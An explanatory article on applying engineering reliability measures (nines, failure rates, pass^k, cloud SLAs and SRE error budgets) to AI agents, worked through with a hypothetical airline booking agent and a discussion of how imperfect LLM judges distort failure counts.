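# Engineering reliability targets as yardsticks for AI agents

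## What a reliability target states, and how an AI agent fails

Reliability engineering studies how often systems fail, why they fail and how to make failures rarer. In most of its branches, the aim is expressed as a number. Companies that run online services promise to keep them working for a stated percentage of the time. Software teams count defects per thousand lines of code, factories count defects per million opportunities, and aircraft designers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

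AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking or repairing software. They have no established tradition of reliability targets. Researchers mostly report the share of test tasks an agent completes, often from a single attempt at each, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). Engineering reliability targets are attractive as yardsticks for agents because they are based on decades of practice. But a figure such as 99.9% means little unless we know what counts as a failure and what the remaining 0.1% is a share of.

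### The four parts of a target

A usable target has four parts: a definition of failure, an exposure unit, a number, and a way to show that the system meets the number. The exposure unit is what engineers count failures against, such as an hour, a request or a line of code.

Standard definitions of reliability come close to this list. In the NASA guide *Reliability*, Adams writes that a complete reliability statement gives a probability, the item's intended function, a time and a set of conditions. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, also requires an explicit definition of failure and allows time to be measured in cycles, miles or landings. A note in *reliability of an item*, an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s online vocabulary, Electropedia, adds that the units should always be stated clearly. The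 four-part version still covers the conditions on Adams's list. Some belong in the definition of failure, since a radio that stops working under water has not failed if nobody promised it would work there. Others belong in the demonstration, because a test supports claims only about the conditions it reproduces.

Adams gives the example of a TACAN set, a radio navigation receiver for aircraft, that has a 0.9991 probability of operating as its specification requires for the next 10 hours in flight. Failure here means departing from that specification, the exposure unit is a ten-hour flight, and the number is 0.9991. Adams notes that the fourth part is incomplete because a single best guess should come with a confidence interval. Even that interval would cover only the uncertainty in the model's parameters.

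The exposure unit also affects how reliability is demonstrated. According to *Reliability Test Planning Guidance*, from DOT&E, the US Defense Department's testing office, the length of the test depends on whether the requirement is pass/fail, as for a fuse that must ignite with a probability above 90%, or runs over time. For agents, though, the definition of failure is probably the hardest part to settle. If an agent moves a passenger to the correct flight but does not mention the change fee, the task succeeded by the airline's records, but the passenger may well disagree.

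### Availability, failure rate, probability per demand and nines

Availability is the share of time during which a system works. If a system runs for a mean time to failure (MTTF) before each breakdown and then needs a mean time to repair (MTTR),

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 99.9%. A service that runs for 10,000 hours between failures and takes ten hours to repair has the same availability, although it fails a tenth as often.

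A failure rate, usually written λ, counts failures per hour of operation. When the rate is constant, the probability of running for a time t without failure is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

A constant failure rate is an assumption, and it can greatly affect the predicted reliability. Adams compares two products with the same mean life of 100 hours on a mission of 10 hours. If the first fails at a constant rate of 1/100 per hour, it survives the mission with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.905. If the lifetimes of the second follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours, its probability of survival is 0.988. The first product is therefore about eight times as likely to fail during the mission.

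For some systems running time is the wrong scale. A car starter either works or does not when the driver turns the key, so the natural measure is the probability of failure per demand, q = failures / demands. Safety engineers use this measure for protective functions that rarely have to act, and a rate per hour for those that work continuously, as guidance from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains. One measure converts into the other once the traffic is known: a system that receives n demands per hour and fails each with probability q has on average

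λ = n × q failures per hour.

Nines are a shorthand for a success rate p:

nines = −log10(1 − p).

A success rate of 99.9% is three nines, and 95% is 1.3 nines. The shorthand omits the exposure unit. The TACAN set's reliability of 0.9991 over ten hours is 3.0 nines, but at a constant failure rate the same set has 4.0 nines over a one-hour flight.

### Why identical requests can end differently

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads the request, its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, then writes the next step, such as a database look-up. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to what the model reads next, and the loop continues until the task is done. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes this as a cycle from state to output to action to observation and back to an updated state.

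The most direct source of randomness in an agent's loop is the model's text generation. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service model assigns 64% to looking up the order, 20% to escalating the case, 14% to asking a clarifying question and 2% to denying the request. Two customers with the same complaint can therefore trigger different first actions, and every later step in a run builds on the first.

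The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token, and at zero the decoder always takes the top one. Runs still differ at zero, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, because computers round when they add. The order of addition therefore changes the last digits, and that order depends partly on which requests the server processes together. Another user's simultaneous request can thus change which of two nearly tied tokens the decoder picks. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that variation persisted at temperature zero, with runs often diverging within the first few percent of their tokens. The agent's surroundings can also change between otherwise identical runs. For example, another customer may take the last seat on a flight, which no model setting can prevent.

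The calculations from here on use one example, an AI booking agent that changes airline reservations. All of its figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The agent handles 1,000 requests a day, takes 20 actions per request, and gets 95% of requests right. The other 5% include severe failures, which occur in one of every 10,000 requests. A severe failure causes large or irreversible harm, such as cancelling the wrong passenger's ticket on a full flight.

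The agent has two failure rates because a single average would hide the more important one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score for the same reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well on average.

### Random and systematic failure

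Engineers of safety equipment classify failures by their origin, and this determines which failures they try to quantify. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces the definitions from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure results from degradation in a physical part and occurs at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate the rate of such failures across many parts with reasonable accuracy. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification or the software, and only a change to the design, procedures or documentation can remove it. According to the standard, engineers cannot accurately quantify systematic failures with statistics because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

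Every failure must be classed as either random or systematic. Ladkin warns that "random" does not have its statistical meaning here: "It means that your kit breaks." By that definition, an agent's errors are systematic, because its weights, the numbers inside the model that training has fixed, do not wear out. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, standards committees chose to count random failures in the failure-rate calculation and leave out systematic ones. Such a calculation would cover breakdowns of the booking agent's servers but leave out nearly everything its customers complain about.

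Another standard, ISO/TR 12489, separates random from systematic failures differently. As quoted in *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, it allows random failures to depend on demands as well as on time, and counts human slips from inattention, stress or tiredness among them. A systematic failure occurs with probability 1 whenever its conditions hold. If an agent mishandles the same request three times in ten, the failure looks random by this test. In principle it is deterministic given the exact random draws, the batch on the server and the state of the database, but an operator rarely knows those conditions in advance and so has to treat them as chance.

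A more useful description combines the two ideas. A fixed agent has a fixed, usually unknown, probability of success on a given task (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). Repeating the task can change the outcome but not this probability, which differs from task to task. The agent's errors are therefore random within a task and systematic between tasks, and the amount of each matters in practice.

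Suppose the booking agent's failures all fall on one kind of request, say tickets that include an infant on a parent's lap, and that these make up 5% of traffic. Retrying these requests does not help. If their share doubles in the school holidays, the success rate drops to 90% even though the agent has not changed. If the failures were spread evenly over all requests, a second attempt would usually succeed and the holidays would make no difference. The overall success rate is 95% in both cases. That figure can be relied on only for the mix of requests it was measured on, and a new version of the model can change the probability of success for every task at once.

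Experiments suggest that real agents have both kinds of failure. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) removed the randomness from decoding, including variation caused by batching, in three models that operate desktop software. Two became more consistent, one became less so, and none succeeded every time on all the tasks it could sometimes do. In a separate test with stronger models, they rewrote vague instructions to make the criteria for success explicit, and the models completed more tasks on every repeat. A failure that goes away when someone corrects the instructions closely fits the IEC definition of a systematic failure.

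### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures from research on agents separate occasional success from dependable success. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1^5 = 0.99999, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.9^5 = 0.59. Pass@5 is relevant when someone can recognise the good attempt and the bad ones do no damage. A programmer with a thorough set of tests may be in that position, but an airline is not, because its agent cannot always reverse a ticket cancellation. Pass^k is closer to what a company needs when it sends the same kind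 of request every day.

Both formulas hold for a single task. For a collection of tasks, the measure has to be calculated for each task and then averaged, and the result generally differs from applying the formula to the average success rate. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of exactly 0.90. Measured agents fall between this extreme and the one where every task has the same success rate. Devstral-2, a coding model in the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, succeeded on 63.5% of single attempts. From that rate, the formulas predict a pass@5 of about 99% and a pass^5 of about 10%, but the measured values were 76% and 49%. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also found systematic departures from p^k. Failures cluster on particular tasks, so retries succeed less often than they would if failures were independent, and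 the agent is more dependable on the tasks it does well.

The unbiased estimate of pass^k from n attempts with c successes is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For k = 5, nine successes in ten attempts give 126/252, or 0.50. Raising the observed success rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

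### One agent in several units

The assumed figures for the booking agent look very different from one exposure unit to the next.

| Exposure unit | Units per day | Requests handled wrongly, per unit | Severe failures, per unit | Nines against severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 20,000 | 0.0026 | 0.000005 | 5.3 |
| Request | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 4.0 |
| Hour | 24 | 2.1 | 0.0042 | 2.4 |
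| Day | 1 | 50 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The per-action figures assume that failures are spread evenly and independently across the 20 actions, and the per-hour figures assume steady traffic around the clock. The last column shows, as a number of nines, the probability that one unit passes without a severe failure. An operator could advertise more than five nines per action and still expect a severe failure every ten days.

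Reliability figures in different units are easy to compare wrongly. An agent that succeeds at 99.7% of actions completes only about 94% of requests that take 20 actions each. It is therefore less reliable than a rival that completes 97% of requests, even though its seller can quote the higher figure. Hourly failure rates also depend on traffic. If the airline doubles the number of requests, the hourly failure rate doubles while the rate per request stays the same. Hourly rates also depend on whether the hours are clock time or the agent's working time. If we assume that each request takes three minutes and many run side by side, the agent accumulates 50 working hours in a day, and 0.0042 severe failures per clock hour becomes 0.002 per working hour.

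Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and how far the booking agent exceeds it depends heavily on the unit chosen. The agent's rate of severe failures is about 4 million times the limit when measured per clock hour, 100,000 times per request, and 5,000 times per action. None of these ratios compares equivalent things, because a flight hour is an hour in the operation of one aircraft, while an hour of the booking service covers about 42 customers, and a wrongly cancelled ticket is far less serious than a crash.

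## Uptime nines in service agreements

A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract in which a provider commits to a level of service and owes the customer compensation if it falls short. The compensation is normally service credits, which are discounts on the customer's bills. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* warns that an SLA does not cover problems outside its own definition of downtime. A service level objective (SLO), by contrast, is usually a target that a company sets for itself.

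Most service-level agreements for online services promise a percentage of uptime over a month. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a promise of 99.9% allows 0.001 × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes of downtime.

| Availability | Nines | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Booking agent's requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3 | 36 hours | 1,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 7.2 hours | 300 |
| 99.5% | 2.3 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
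| 99.9% | 3 | 43.2 minutes | 30 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 4.3 minutes | 3 |
| 99.999% | 5 | 26 seconds | 0.3 |

The last column assumes that the agent's 30,000 monthly requests arrive evenly and that every request arriving during downtime fails.

### What counts as downtime

An agent usually reaches its language model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Each reply carries a status code. Code 200 means the server handled the call, and codes 500 to 599 mean the server failed. Cloud companies use these codes to define failure in their SLAs for models.

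AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to models from several companies through Bedrock. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) commits AWS to 99.9% monthly uptime in each region. AWS calculates the share of a customer's calls that did not return a 500 error in each five-minute interval, then averages those shares over the month. An interval with no calls counts as fully available. AWS credits the customer 10% of the month's charges if uptime is below 99.9%, 25% if it is below 99%, and 100% if it is below 95%.

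Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified on 30 June 2026, sets an uptime target of 99.5%, or 95% for models that Google designates for shorter availability. The 19 May version did not have the 95% exception. Downtime begins only when more than 5% of valid calls return a server error, and it counts only if it lasts at least five consecutive minutes. For models with the 99.5% target, customers receive a credit of 10% if uptime falls below 99.5%, 25% below 99% and 50% below 95%.

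The two definitions can give very different results for the same month. The calculations below assume that traffic is steady and that every failed call returns a 500 code.

| What happens during a 30-day month | Uptime and credit at AWS | Uptime and credit at Google |
|---|---|---|
| One total outage of five hours | 99.3%, 10% | 99.3%, 10% |
| 4% of calls fail, spread evenly | 96%, 25% | 100%, none |
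| A total outage for four minutes of every hour | 93.3%, 100% | 100%, none |
| Every call returns a wrong answer | 100%, none | 100%, none |

Exclusions narrow the promise further. AWS excludes problems caused by events beyond its reasonable control, customer mistakes, or underlying software that makes a model crash repeatedly or stop working. Google excludes most features not yet released for general use, along with errors caused by quotas, which limit how much traffic a customer may send. When a storm grounds a day's flights, thousands of passengers want to rebook at once. If the airline's booking agent hits its quota and stops working, Google does not count that as downtime.

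Customers also have to prove the failure. AWS requires a claim with the customer's own logs and a list of every five-minute interval in which availability fell below 100%. Google also requires log files, and notice within 30 days. Both companies make the credit the customer's only remedy. A five-hour outage would stop about 208 passengers from changing their flights. If the booking agent's model costs $3,000 a month, the airline would get a $300 credit.

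### What model providers promise and deliver

OpenAI charges more for its strongest service commitments. Its *Fast mode for API Customers* lists a 99.9% uptime SLA for every model in a faster, more expensive pay-as-you-go service. *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists the same figure for enterprises that buy capacity in advance, and a diagram there shows 99.5% for ordinary pay-as-you-go use. Most of the older models in Fast mode also have an SLA for speed, but the GPT-6 models do not. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* says only that eligible enterprise agreements may provide credits when the service misses a speed target.

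Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes its standard service as "best-effort availability" and gives no percentage. Its *Service tiers* also lists a Priority Tier that targets 99.5% uptime, but the company no longer sells it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025), which announced reserved capacity for a Claude model, gave the same target. In all these reserved or premium services, some traffic can spill over into a standard tier when a customer sends more than it has paid for or increases its traffic too quickly, so the customer may lose the stronger commitment at its busiest time.

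Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that helps companies negotiate software contracts, reports that Microsoft commits to 99.9% uptime for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. It notes that the service agreement measures only whether the service answered. In *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, the consultancy says it won a client a 99.9% commitment after a four-hour outage, with credits worth 30 days of fees for any future breach. The consultancy is advertising its own services here, but the case suggests that large customers can get better terms than the published ones.

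Some providers report uptime well below three nines on their own status pages. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites availability of about 99.05% for Anthropic's API over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, where 99.9% would have allowed about two, and Uptime Institute calls it substandard for enterprise use. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June, and its published figure had risen to 99.46%, or about 12 hours of downtime, by 26 August.

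OpenAI (2026) reported uptime of 99.99% for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026. The company cautions that these figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, so a customer who depends on one model may have a worse experience. The figures also predate the 36 incidents that Notebookcheck counted on OpenAI's public list for July 2026 and the 19 it counted for August. Those counts don't show how long the incidents lasted or how many customers they affected.

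A status page is a weaker source than its two decimal places suggest. Anthropic's runs on Statuspage, as the code that Anthropic publishes for displaying its status shows. According to Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, the software calculates

uptime = 1 − (minutes of major outage + 0.3 × minutes of partial outage) / total minutes.

Statuspage's formula counts only part of a partial outage as downtime and doesn't count degraded performance at all. The provider decides which label an incident gets and can edit the history afterwards. GitHub uses the same weights and describes its calculations as industry standard, but some other status-page software counts partial outages in full. Under Statuspage's formula, Anthropic's 12 hours of downtime could be 12 hours of total failure or 39 hours in which the service failed for some of its users.

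User reports provide an outside check. Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports to Downdetector, a site where people report outages, and counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number. It found six such days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). Part of the rise may come from growth in users. Ookla took the median over the whole period, so a service that gained many users would cross the threshold more easily towards the end, even if it failed no more often.

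### Services in series, retries and fallback providers

A booking agent needs more than a language model. Suppose that it also depends on a reservation system, a payment service, a login service and an email service, and that it cannot finish a request if any of the five is down. If the services fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

A = A₁ × A₂ × A₃ × A₄ × A₅ = 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995.

Five services with three nines each thus give the agent 99.5%, and the allowed downtime grows from 43 minutes a month to 3.6 hours.

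Microsoft advises against multiplying SLA percentages in this way, partly because services rarely fail independently. This matters little for services in series, because the independent case is already close to the worst one. Availability is 99.5% if the five outages never overlap and 99.9% if they always coincide. Microsoft's more serious objection is that each SLA has its own definitions and exclusions. Google's 99.5% and AWS's 99.9% measure different things, as the table of outages above shows, so their product has no clear meaning. The calculation works better with downtime that the airline has measured itself.

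Real agents lose tools this way. In November 2026, Anthropic logged an incident in which a fault at Microsoft 365 caused errors for about a day in the mail, calendar and search tools Claude uses to work with Microsoft's software.

The usual reply to this arithmetic is that software can recover from many failures. Retries work very well against brief, scattered errors. Suppose each of the booking agent's 20 actions needs one call to the model, and each call fails independently with probability 0.001. Without retries, 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2% of requests, would hit at least one error. If the agent repeats each failed call once, only about one request in 50,000 would still fail.

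Retrying is less useful in a long outage, because the second call fails for the same reason as the first. The agent can wait until the service returns, which is fine for a passenger who flies next month but not for one at the gate. Retrying is also risky when an action changes something. If the connection drops after the reservation system has issued a ticket but before the agent receives the confirmation, an agent that retries without checking will buy a second ticket. Programmers guard against this by giving each action a unique identifier, so that the reservation system can recognise a repeat.

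For longer outages, an operator can switch to a fallback provider. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), an analysis of 156 high-severity incidents in services that run language models, recommends automating this switch for fast recovery. If two providers fail independently and each is up 99.5% of the time, both are down at once for 0.005² of the time, or about one minute a month.

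The expected downtime depends heavily on whether the two providers' outages are independent. If one outage in 20 hits both at once, it rises from one minute a month to about 12. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026, according to Downdetector data reported in *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026). CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause, so the overlap may have been a coincidence. Much of the press coverage blamed a Microsoft data-centre region, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's official incident history.

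Switching to another product from the same company offers less protection. In July 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported a fault that raised error rates in OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex at the same time, the company's fourth disruption in four days. But switching to a different company's model changes the agent, so the airline would have to measure the fallback's success rate separately.

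### Downtime compared with wrong answers

Retries and fallback can bring an agent's availability to 99.9% or better. At 99.9%, one booking request in 1,000 fails because the service is down, and about 50 in 1,000 fail because the agent handles them wrongly. The SLA covers only the downtime. Over a month, the airline loses 30 requests to downtime and about 1,500 to the agent's mistakes, including three severe failures. Paying for five nines of uptime would prevent nearly all of the downtime failures but wouldn't reduce the agent's mistakes.

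Even at the 99.05% uptime that Anthropic's API recorded in the spring, the airline would lose about 285 requests a month to downtime, less than a fifth of the number that the agent gets wrong. The two would be equal only at 95% uptime, the figure in Google's exception for certain models. An agent would need a success rate of around 99.9% before a three-nines SLA covered half of its failures.

The two kinds of failure also differ in how easy they are to notice. A failed call returns an error code, so the airline can ask the passenger to try again or pass the case to staff. A change to the wrong date returns code 200, and the passenger may only discover the mistake at the airport. But an outage can also leave a passenger without a seat, if the model becomes unavailable after the agent has cancelled the old flight and before it has booked the new one.

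None of the providers' commitments described here covers whether an answer is correct. Outcome-based pricing, in which the customer pays only for tasks the agent completes successfully, is one way to bring correctness into a contract. It is weaker than a guarantee because the vendor gives up its fee when the agent fails but does not promise that failures will be rare, and a fee of a dollar or so would be small compensation for a wrongly cancelled ticket.

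Such a contract also has to define success, and the measured success rate could depend mostly on that definition. If success means that the passenger did not ask for further help, the vendor gets paid for a booking with a wrong date that nobody has noticed yet. If the passenger has to confirm the change, the vendor loses its fee whenever a satisfied passenger closes the chat without replying. Comparing the final booking with the original request comes closest to what the airline wants, but someone has to establish what the passenger asked for, and checking every booking by hand would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

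## Error budgets for wrong answers and wrong actions

An airline can set its own target for correct answers even if its model provider makes no promise about them. The best-known method comes from site reliability engineering, Google's practice of having software engineers run its services. Google applies the method mainly to outages and slow responses, but the arithmetic is the same for wrong bookings.

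### From a target to a budget

The method begins with a service level indicator (SLI), the measurement on which the target is set. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends a ratio:

SLI = good events / total events.

The SLO is the value the SLI should reach over a stated period, and the error budget is 100% minus the SLO. In Google's example, a service with an SLO of 99.9% receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so it may fail 3,000 of them. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

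An error budget is meant to settle a dispute between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who run a service, who are wary of changes. Changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Google's *Introduction*. Developers can keep releasing as long as some of the budget is left. Once it is gone, releases stop until the service is back within its SLO. Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy* exempts security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs from this freeze, and calls for a formal review of any incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a last resort and suggests first moving some of the developers' time from features to reliability.

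Engineers track the burn rate so they can act before the budget runs out. The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the rate the SLO permits. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly as long as the period.

Suppose the airline sets an SLO of 99% of requests handled correctly over 30 days. If the booking agent handles 30,000 requests in that time, it can get 300 wrong before its error budget runs out. At its assumed success rate of 95%, it gets 50 wrong every day, so its burn rate is 5 and the budget lasts six days. The table applies the alert thresholds from Google's *Alerting on SLOs* to the same SLO.

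| Burn rate | Measured over | Failure rate | 30-day budget lasts | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 14.4% | 2.1 days | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 6% | 5 days | Page an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 3% | 10 days | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 1% | 30 days | Open a ticket |

A burn rate of 5 warrants a ticket that someone can handle over the next few days. But the agent handles only about 250 requests in six hours, so chance alone would push its failure rate above 6% in nearly a fifth of six-hour windows. Google warns that such alerts work poorly for services with little traffic.

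The release freeze suits this agent badly. A freeze helps when recent changes caused the failures, but the booking agent would keep making 50 mistakes a day without any changes. Fixing it requires a change, such as clearer instructions or a better model. For targets that are still out of reach, Google suggests an aspirational SLO, which the team tracks without having to act on it. The airline could enforce a 94% target, with a budget of 1,800 bad requests, and track 99% as the aspirational one. The enforced target would still reveal a deterioration. If a holiday rush of difficult requests pushed the success rate down to 90%, the agent would use up the budget in 18 days.

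### Why the target is below 100%

Google considers 100% the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the exceptions. Users would not notice the difference between a perfect service and a very reliable one, because their own internet connections fail more often than the very reliable service does. Google has measured typical background error rates of between 0.01% and 1% for internet providers. Another reason is cost. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only $900 to a service with $1 million in revenue. Finally, a team could never update its service if it were not allowed to cause any failures.

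The argument about unnoticed failures does not apply well to wrong answers. A poor phone signal can hide a short outage, but it cannot make a correct booking wrong. The nearest equivalent to this background noise is the rate at which passengers and airline staff make booking mistakes.

The cost argument does apply to agents, but the sums are different because correcting a wrong booking can cost more than the request was worth. If we assume that each wrong booking costs the airline $40, raising the success rate from 95% to 99% saves $48,000 a month, and raising it to 99.9% saves another $10,800. The argument about updates is probably stronger for agents than for ordinary software. An agent with a target of 100% would miss it on the first day of every month, and the airline would learn nothing from the miss.

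### Finding failures that return no error code

The availability SLI in Google's worked example, like the providers' SLAs, counts only server errors, so it would miss nearly all of the booking agent's mistakes. *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, describes a hypothetical company whose agent meets a 99.9% target for successful responses all year while support tickets rise by 40%. To run an error budget on correctness, the airline needs another way to find wrong answers.

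The most direct way to find failures is to have people read a random sample of conversations. If staff review 600 of the month's 30,000 requests, they should find about 30 failures, enough to show that the agent's success rate is far from 99%. They would almost certainly find no severe failures, since the expected number in the sample is 0.06. Reviewers also miss some failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other flagged 9, and 8 of these were the same. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

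Software can check the final state of the booking instead. Google suggests measuring correctness by feeding in test cases with known answers or by recomputing a sample of results with a slower, independent method. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google's engineers apply a strict version of this to the agents that help them respond to outages. An agent's proposed fix counts as correct only if it exactly matches the verified answer, including the program and version to roll back, so a vague suggestion to roll something back gets no credit.

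Such checks cost little to run and are consistent, but they need a correct answer to compare with. The airline has one for test requests it wrote itself, but those cover only a small part of what passengers ask for. For real requests, software can check whether the name matches and the fare rules allow the change, but it can't check whether the passenger wanted Tuesday, and it would miss a change fee that the agent failed to mention.

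Complaints come from the people who know what they wanted, but they can arrive weeks late. They also match other measures only loosely. When Google plotted daily support tickets against budget loss for one service, the two were correlated, but the service lost 10% of its budget on a day with only 5 tickets and none on a day with 40. Complaints are still useful for catching failures that nobody thought to measure. Google's Detectr system groups reports from social media, forums and customer support, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that engineers learned of many outages mainly through it.

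Faster signals of dissatisfaction include passengers rephrasing a request, giving up or asking for a person. The tianpan.co essay recommends a quick budget based on signals like these and a slower one based on graded samples. If the graded budget is overspent while the quick one looks healthy, the freeze applies and the team also has to fix the quick signal.

Many companies use a second language model as a judge because it can read every conversation at low cost. The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had such a judge. In one batch of test conversations, the automatic release check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of the 23 confirmed defects.

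The judge model was only part of the problem. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the contents of the order or the customer's confirmation of it. The scoring form had no category for either, so the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The release check ignored those scores anyway and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The test conversations over-represented difficult cases from a single coffee brand, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the study is still a good reason to test the whole monitoring system with known failures before relying on its failure count.

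### How an imperfect judge distorts the count

Even a well-connected judge makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some failures and flags some good runs. Let π be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge flags, and f the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. The reported failure rate is then

r = sπ + f(1 − π).

Assume that the judge catches 90% of failures and flags 2% of good runs. If the true failure rate is 1%,

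r = 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288,

so the judge reports 2.9%. Good runs are so much more common than failures that a small share of them outweighs nearly all of the real failures. Over 30 days, an agent that exactly met the 99% SLO would make 300 mistakes. The judge would flag 270 of them along with 594 good requests. The airline would think the budget had run out on day 11 and would freeze releases for an agent that was on target. Even a perfect agent would appear to spend its budget twice over.

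*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. For the judge assumed here, false alarms and missed failures cancel out at a true failure rate of 16.7%. The booking agent's true failure rate of 5% would be measured as 6.4%.

If s and f are known, solving the equation for π removes the bias:

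π = (r − f) / (s − f).

Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who were estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The airline has to estimate s and f from conversations that people have also graded, and near a failure rate of 1% the corrected rate is very sensitive to f. If f is 2% but the airline estimates it at 1%, the same reported rate gives a corrected failure rate of 2.1%, about twice the true rate. An estimate of 3% gives a negative rate. Measuring f precisely enough to avoid such errors takes a lot of grading. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The model identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of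 94 dissimilar ones. Three in 94 is 3.2%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 9%.

It may therefore be better to have people grade the agent than the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than people grading a random sample of the same size. The judge assumed here meets that condition only when the true failure rate is above about 3%. At 1%, its corrected estimate has 2.6 times the variance of the direct one. The judge therefore becomes less useful for counting failures as the agent approaches its target.

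The correction also assumes that s and f stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models depends on this assumption, and that the estimate becomes unstable when s is not much larger than f. A new version of the booking agent may make subtler mistakes, and the judge may miss more of them, so the airline would have to recalibrate the judge with every release. When a monitoring system reports no failures, as in the batch with 23 defects, the formula gives zero or a negative number however many failures there were.

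A judge is more reliable for finding failures than for counting them. Staff who read the 864 flagged requests, about 29 a day, would find 270 of the 300 real failures and could fix many of them before the passenger travels. A random sample of all requests would still be the better basis for the error budget.

### Separate budgets for severe failures

A single error budget counts a wrongly cancelled ticket the same as a forgotten seat preference. The booking agent makes 1,500 mistakes a month, of which three (0.2%) are severe. If an update halved the ordinary mistakes but raised the severe ones from 3 to 30, the burn rate would fall by almost half, and the airline would mistake a dangerous update for an improvement.

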